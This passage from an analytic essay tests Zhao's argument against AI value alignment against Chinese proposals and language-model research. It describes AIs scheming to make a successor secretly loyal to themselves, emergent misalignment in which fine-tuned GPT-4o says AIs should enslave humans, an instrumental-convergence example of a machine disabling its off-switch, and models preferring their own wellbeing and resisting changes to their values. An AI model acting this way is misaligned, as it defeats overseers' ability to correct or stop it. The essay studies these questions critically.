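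The conflict between human values supports Zhao's argument less than their selfishness does. Selfishness is a fault in the values, so a machine that copied them would copy the fault. Conflict shows only that somebody has to choose between values, which raises the question of who has the power to choose. Zhao's earlier warning that a machine with one group's values would despise everyone else holds only if the machine has also learned intolerance. The daughter can lose the vote without despising her brothers, and a machine could likewise learn a fair procedure, or learn to leave some decisions alone.

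### Other Chinese proposals

Several Chinese writers share some of Zhao's worries without concluding that people should give up on the values of AI. Feng Xiang, a legal scholar, warned in a 2019 public discussion that humans have no single common interest, so the people who train machines will give them different values. He called self-interest the first principle of capitalist society, and said that a machine that learned this principle would fight for its own interests, which would be the beginning of humanity's destruction. This is close to Zhao's argument, but Feng blames capitalist society, while Zhao blames human nature. If Feng is right, people could improve the values that AI is aligned with by changing the society.

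Tang Shiqi, the dean of international relations at Peking University, comes to a similar view in *When Machines Begin to Think, How Should Humans Live with Them?* (2026). He describes AI as a mirror of human intelligence and thinks the deception, hatred and war among people are bound to show up in its thinking. He concludes that people should first learn to treat one another humanely. Zeng also wants human values to evolve, and sees a real danger that they will evolve too slowly. Both seem right, but developers are training machines now and need to know what to do in the meantime.

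Chenyang Li, who also contributed to the volume containing Zhao's 2021 chapter, wants people to make AI as ethical as they can. It need not copy their conduct, since people can often recognise better behaviour than their own, and many parents raise children who are kinder than they are.

Another approach is to look for values that everybody shares. Liu argues for this, and so does a November 2026 *People's Daily* article whose title calls for shaping AI's values with the "common values of all humanity". In official Chinese usage, these are peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy and freedom. All six are ideals, so Zhao's complaint about greed and cruelty doesn't apply to them. But people agree on the words much more than on their meanings. Governments that all praise democracy disagree about which of them are democracies, and an AI that had to say which ones are would be taking sides.

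Gan and Peng's principle of natural justice is more precise, but an AI that followed it would punish people who cheat. This is sensible among equals but alarming in a superintelligence, especially if Zhao is even partly right about people, because they would cheat often and be punished for it. Gan and Peng would need to limit the severity of the punishments, and that limit would have to come from some other value, such as mercy.

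Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue (2026) argue that values can also flow from AI to people, which they call reverse value alignment. They describe three stages: deception about values, the surrender of human sovereignty, and reverse colonisation. Wang Huanchao also thinks that AI is changing human values, and points out that one system can talk to hundreds of millions of people. If they are right, Zhao's picture of a machine copying a fixed human nature is too simple, because a machine that learned to flatter people could make them vainer and then learn from them again.

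Sun and Wang Jue propose to treat humans and AI as two subjects in balance. They would first align the two in their identity as subjects, their cognitive foundations and their life cycles, and then base value alignment on that. Aligning life cycles is a puzzling idea, since people can copy a program or restore it from a backup.

Xia Yonghong (2025), writing in the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature*, goes furthest towards giving the machine values of its own. He argues that current methods can't capture human values accurately because AI lacks common sense about what is relevant in a situation. He thinks an AI could acquire this common sense by having a body and dealing with the world, and would then develop values from the bottom up. Xia recognises that these values might be hostile to people. He therefore proposes "value symbiosis", with two principles for designers: humans and machines should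 benefit each other's survival, and they should recognise each other's values.

The second principle is a little like *ren* extended to machines. The first is riskier, because a machine can benefit from help with its survival only if it has an interest in surviving. Xia would be giving it something close to the selfish genes that Zhao is glad it lacks. The arrangement would also have to last after the machine became strong enough to do without people.

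## Language models as a test of the argument

Zhao says in his lecture that an AI has no selfish motives of its own, and that aligning it with people would give it some. Both claims are about how machines work, so researchers can check them, at least roughly, on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

### What a model learns before anyone aligns it

Developers make a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, they train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. Training lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 scores 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 scores 4.6. To get a low score on quarrels, boasts, threats and apologies, the model has to learn how people write and speak them.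 The result, called a base model, can continue almost any text in almost any character.

Alignment mostly comes afterwards, in post-training. Developers typically show the model examples of good answers to imitate, and then pairs of answers with the better one marked. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) built small models that each learned from about 550 billion tokens of general text and then from about 4 billion tokens of example conversations, less than 1% as much.

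So human greed gets into the model before alignment begins. A developer who took Zhao's advice and skipped alignment would still have a base model that had learned from people's quarrels as well as their apologies, with no training to prefer the apologies.

Zhao could reply that pretraining is a kind of alignment with people, since he warned against machines that imitate us and a base model does little besides imitate human writing. This is a reasonable reading of his worry, but it shifts his target to language models in general. Alignment training, which he objects to by name, would then be one of the few ways to improve them. He would have to recommend machines that learn without human examples, as AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself.

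### An experiment with stories about AI

Tice and colleagues tested whether a model's behavior depends on what its training text says about AI. They trained four models on text that differed only in its AI-related content. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary web text plus about 1% of extra documents written by other AI systems. For one model, these documents showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and for the other, they showed AIs behaving well.

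They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations with two possible actions each. In one situation, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The extra documents covered situations from the article-based questions but not the textbook-based ones. The table shows how often each base model picked the bad action.

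| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about bad AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about good AIs | 9% | 6% |

The ordinary model's 45% is weak evidence that it tended to seek power, since guessing would give 50%. The extra documents about bad AIs made no difference on the textbook questions. But the documents about good AIs had a large effect, including on situations they did not cover, and they still had an effect after all four models went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model picked the bad action 34% of the time, while the model trained on the documents about good AIs picked it 9% of the time.

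This supports Zhao's belief that machines imitate what they are shown, but it weakens the conclusion he draws from it. The good documents described how an AI ought to behave rather than how people usually do, and the model still learned from them. It also did better than the model trained on little text about AI, even though many of the good documents showed an AI considering the wrong action before rejecting it.

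The models were far smaller than commercial ones, and they only chose between two written answers. The experiment can't show whether a superintelligence would keep to what it had read, especially one that could rewrite its own rules.

### Training that teaches too much

Developers can also teach a model much more than they meant to. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI had already aligned, on 6,000 examples of computer code. In each example, a user asked for help and the assistant's answer contained a security flaw that it did not mention. The trained model then gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. These answers included the claim that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

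Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same flawed code, but changed the prompts so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That model did not become hostile. The first model apparently generalized from deceiving the user rather than from writing bad code.

This is some of the best evidence for Zhao's fear that a machine will learn more than its teachers intend. But it doesn't show that alignment is the source of the bad motives, because GPT-4o behaved well after alignment and got worse when researchers trained it to do harm. The model's hostility probably didn't originate in the 6,000 pieces of code either. Its pretraining data probably included many villains, and the new training made it more likely to write as they do.

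In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found some support for this explanation. The narrow training damaged the model's alignment broadly but unevenly. They could partly predict how well aligned its answers to the test questions would be after the training from its internal activity on the same questions beforehand.

Tice and colleagues tested whether training a model on their documents about good AIs would stop narrow training from spoiling it, and found that it did not. So a developer may teach a model ideals and then undo them with careless training later. These results all concern models that answer questions, and a superintelligence might generalise from its training quite differently.

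### Self-preservation without genes

A machine that had learned nothing from people might still resist them. If it picks whatever actions are most likely to reach its goal, it will try not to be switched off before it gets there, unless something else counts against doing so. This is an example of instrumental convergence, an idea Stephen Omohundro set out in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and Nick Bostrom developed in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

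Suppose a machine has to catalogue a library, and there is a 10% chance that a librarian will switch it off before it finishes. Its chance of finishing is 90% if it leaves the switch alone and, say, 99% if it disables it. It therefore disables the switch, though it has no genes and no fear of death. Similar reasoning would lead it to acquire more computers and to stop anyone from changing its goal, because with a different goal it would not finish the catalogue.

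Suppose the machine also has the goal of leaving the librarians in control. If finishing the catalogue is worth 1 and disabling the switch counts as a loss of more than 0.09, the machine will leave the switch alone. But somebody has to give it that second goal, and doing so is alignment. If Omohundro and Bostrom are right, building the machine without alignment removes a protection.

Zhao could reasonably reply that the machine in the library wants to survive only as a means, and has no reason to go on once it has catalogued the last book. Selfish animals are different because, as Boudry (2025) explains in *The Selfish Machine*, natural selection is brutally competitive and tends to produce selfish creatures. He thinks the crucial question about a superintelligent computer is whether it evolved that way. Today's models did not, so Zhao is right that they lack selfish genes. Zhao's reply is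 also a good reason to give machines short tasks with a clear end, but it wouldn't help a librarian who needed to stop the machine halfway through.

Machines may also come under selection later. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich describe AI researcher Dan Hendrycks's view that AI systems will evolve by natural selection and acquire drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. That would happen most easily if the systems that spread were those best at getting themselves copied. If people did the selecting, they might breed for docility instead, as they did with dogs.

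The weak point of instrumental convergence is its assumption that the machine has a goal that takes time to reach. A program that answers one question and stops gains little from surviving, and it is unclear whether a language model has lasting goals at all.

### The preferences models form

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for something like goals in 23 language models. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly made each model choose between two of them. They then gave every outcome *x* an average value μ and a variance σ², so that

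P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick *x* about 84% of the time. The better this formula fits a model's choices, the more the model chooses as if it had one consistent ranking.

The formula fitted larger models better. If a model chose at random between each pair of outcomes, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle like the one among the dying woman's children. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did.

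Some of the rankings were unpleasant. GPT-4o's choices put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The same model may deny such preferences when asked directly. Larger models also tended to rank an outcome lower if it meant reversing their own preferences.

Zhao could fairly cite GPT-4o as a machine that has become selfish, but the models' rankings do not look like a simple copy of human nature. GPT-4o's makers are American, so it is hard to see whose values it would be copying when it ranks American lives so low. Most of the larger models were also strongly averse to gaining power by physical force, which people have seldom been.

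The study also doesn't establish where the preferences came from. Mazeika and colleagues suspect pretraining, because larger models from different developers had similar preferences and had learned from overlapping text. But developers also align their models in similar ways, so alignment could be part of the explanation. Researchers would need to compare the same models before and after post-training to separate the two.

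This reluctance to change bears on Zhao's claim that a super AI would delete any code of ethics people gave it. A machine that valued honesty would have a reason to keep valuing it, since a dishonest successor would do things it now disapproves of. Bad values would be just as hard to remove, so it becomes more important to get the values right early, while people can still change them. Mazeika and colleagues add that their results do not show today's models actively resisting changes to their values, and choices between written outcomes are poor evidence of what a superintelligence would do.

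### What developers say they want

Zhao describes alignment as fitting AI to human nature, but the two best-known developers describe it differently. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which it presents as a detailed account of the values and behaviour it intends Claude to have. The document lists several Claude models among its authors. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company uses it to generate training examples and to rank answers. The constitution sets priorities, including safety and ethics, and forbids a few things outright, such as help with biological weapons.

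OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

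Both companies pick principles and train their models towards them, so they are aiming at ideals rather than trying to copy how people behave on average. Zhao's account is wrong about what these developers want, though they may still fail to achieve it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not yet fully live up to the new Spec.

The two documents also differ in a way that matters for Zhao's argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. He quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction as the user's decision.

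The assistant could therefore caution the woman with the loud party and still write her letter to the neighbour. It would be working for a quarrelsome person without having become quarrelsome itself. This could be very dangerous if the machine were far more powerful and its owner greedier, and people would then depend on the firm limits that OpenAI sets. A machine with a good character of its own might refuse more often, but if its makers had misjudged that character, it might also refuse when it should obey.

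### Who chooses the principles

If developers choose the principles, the quality of the result depends on the developers. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which other companies and users direct the models. Mor, Abend and colleagues write in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that Anthropic aims to instil in Claude the values the company "wishes it to follow". OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it does not want control of AI concentrated in the hands of a few, but at present a few companies decide what the leading models should value.

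Zhao's remark that people forget their principles when they see a profit applies better to these companies than to their machines. If a company finds that honesty is driving customers away, it can rewrite the document or train its model less strictly. Tice and colleagues acknowledge the related danger that anyone who can shape a model's values can give it bad ones.

One alternative is to let a representative group decide. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly from US census profiles and trained a model to match its preferences. This reduced the model's political bias, including in situations it was not trained on. But the citizens were simulated and all American, so an advocate of tianxia would object that the assembly left out the rest of the world.

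People can read published principles and object to them, which they can't do with human nature. Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions of the Spec and regretted that OpenAI had played down "love humanity", which used to have its own section. Zhao might not share that regret, because he considers a machine that is fond of people a fairy tale, but neither of them had a vote on the change.
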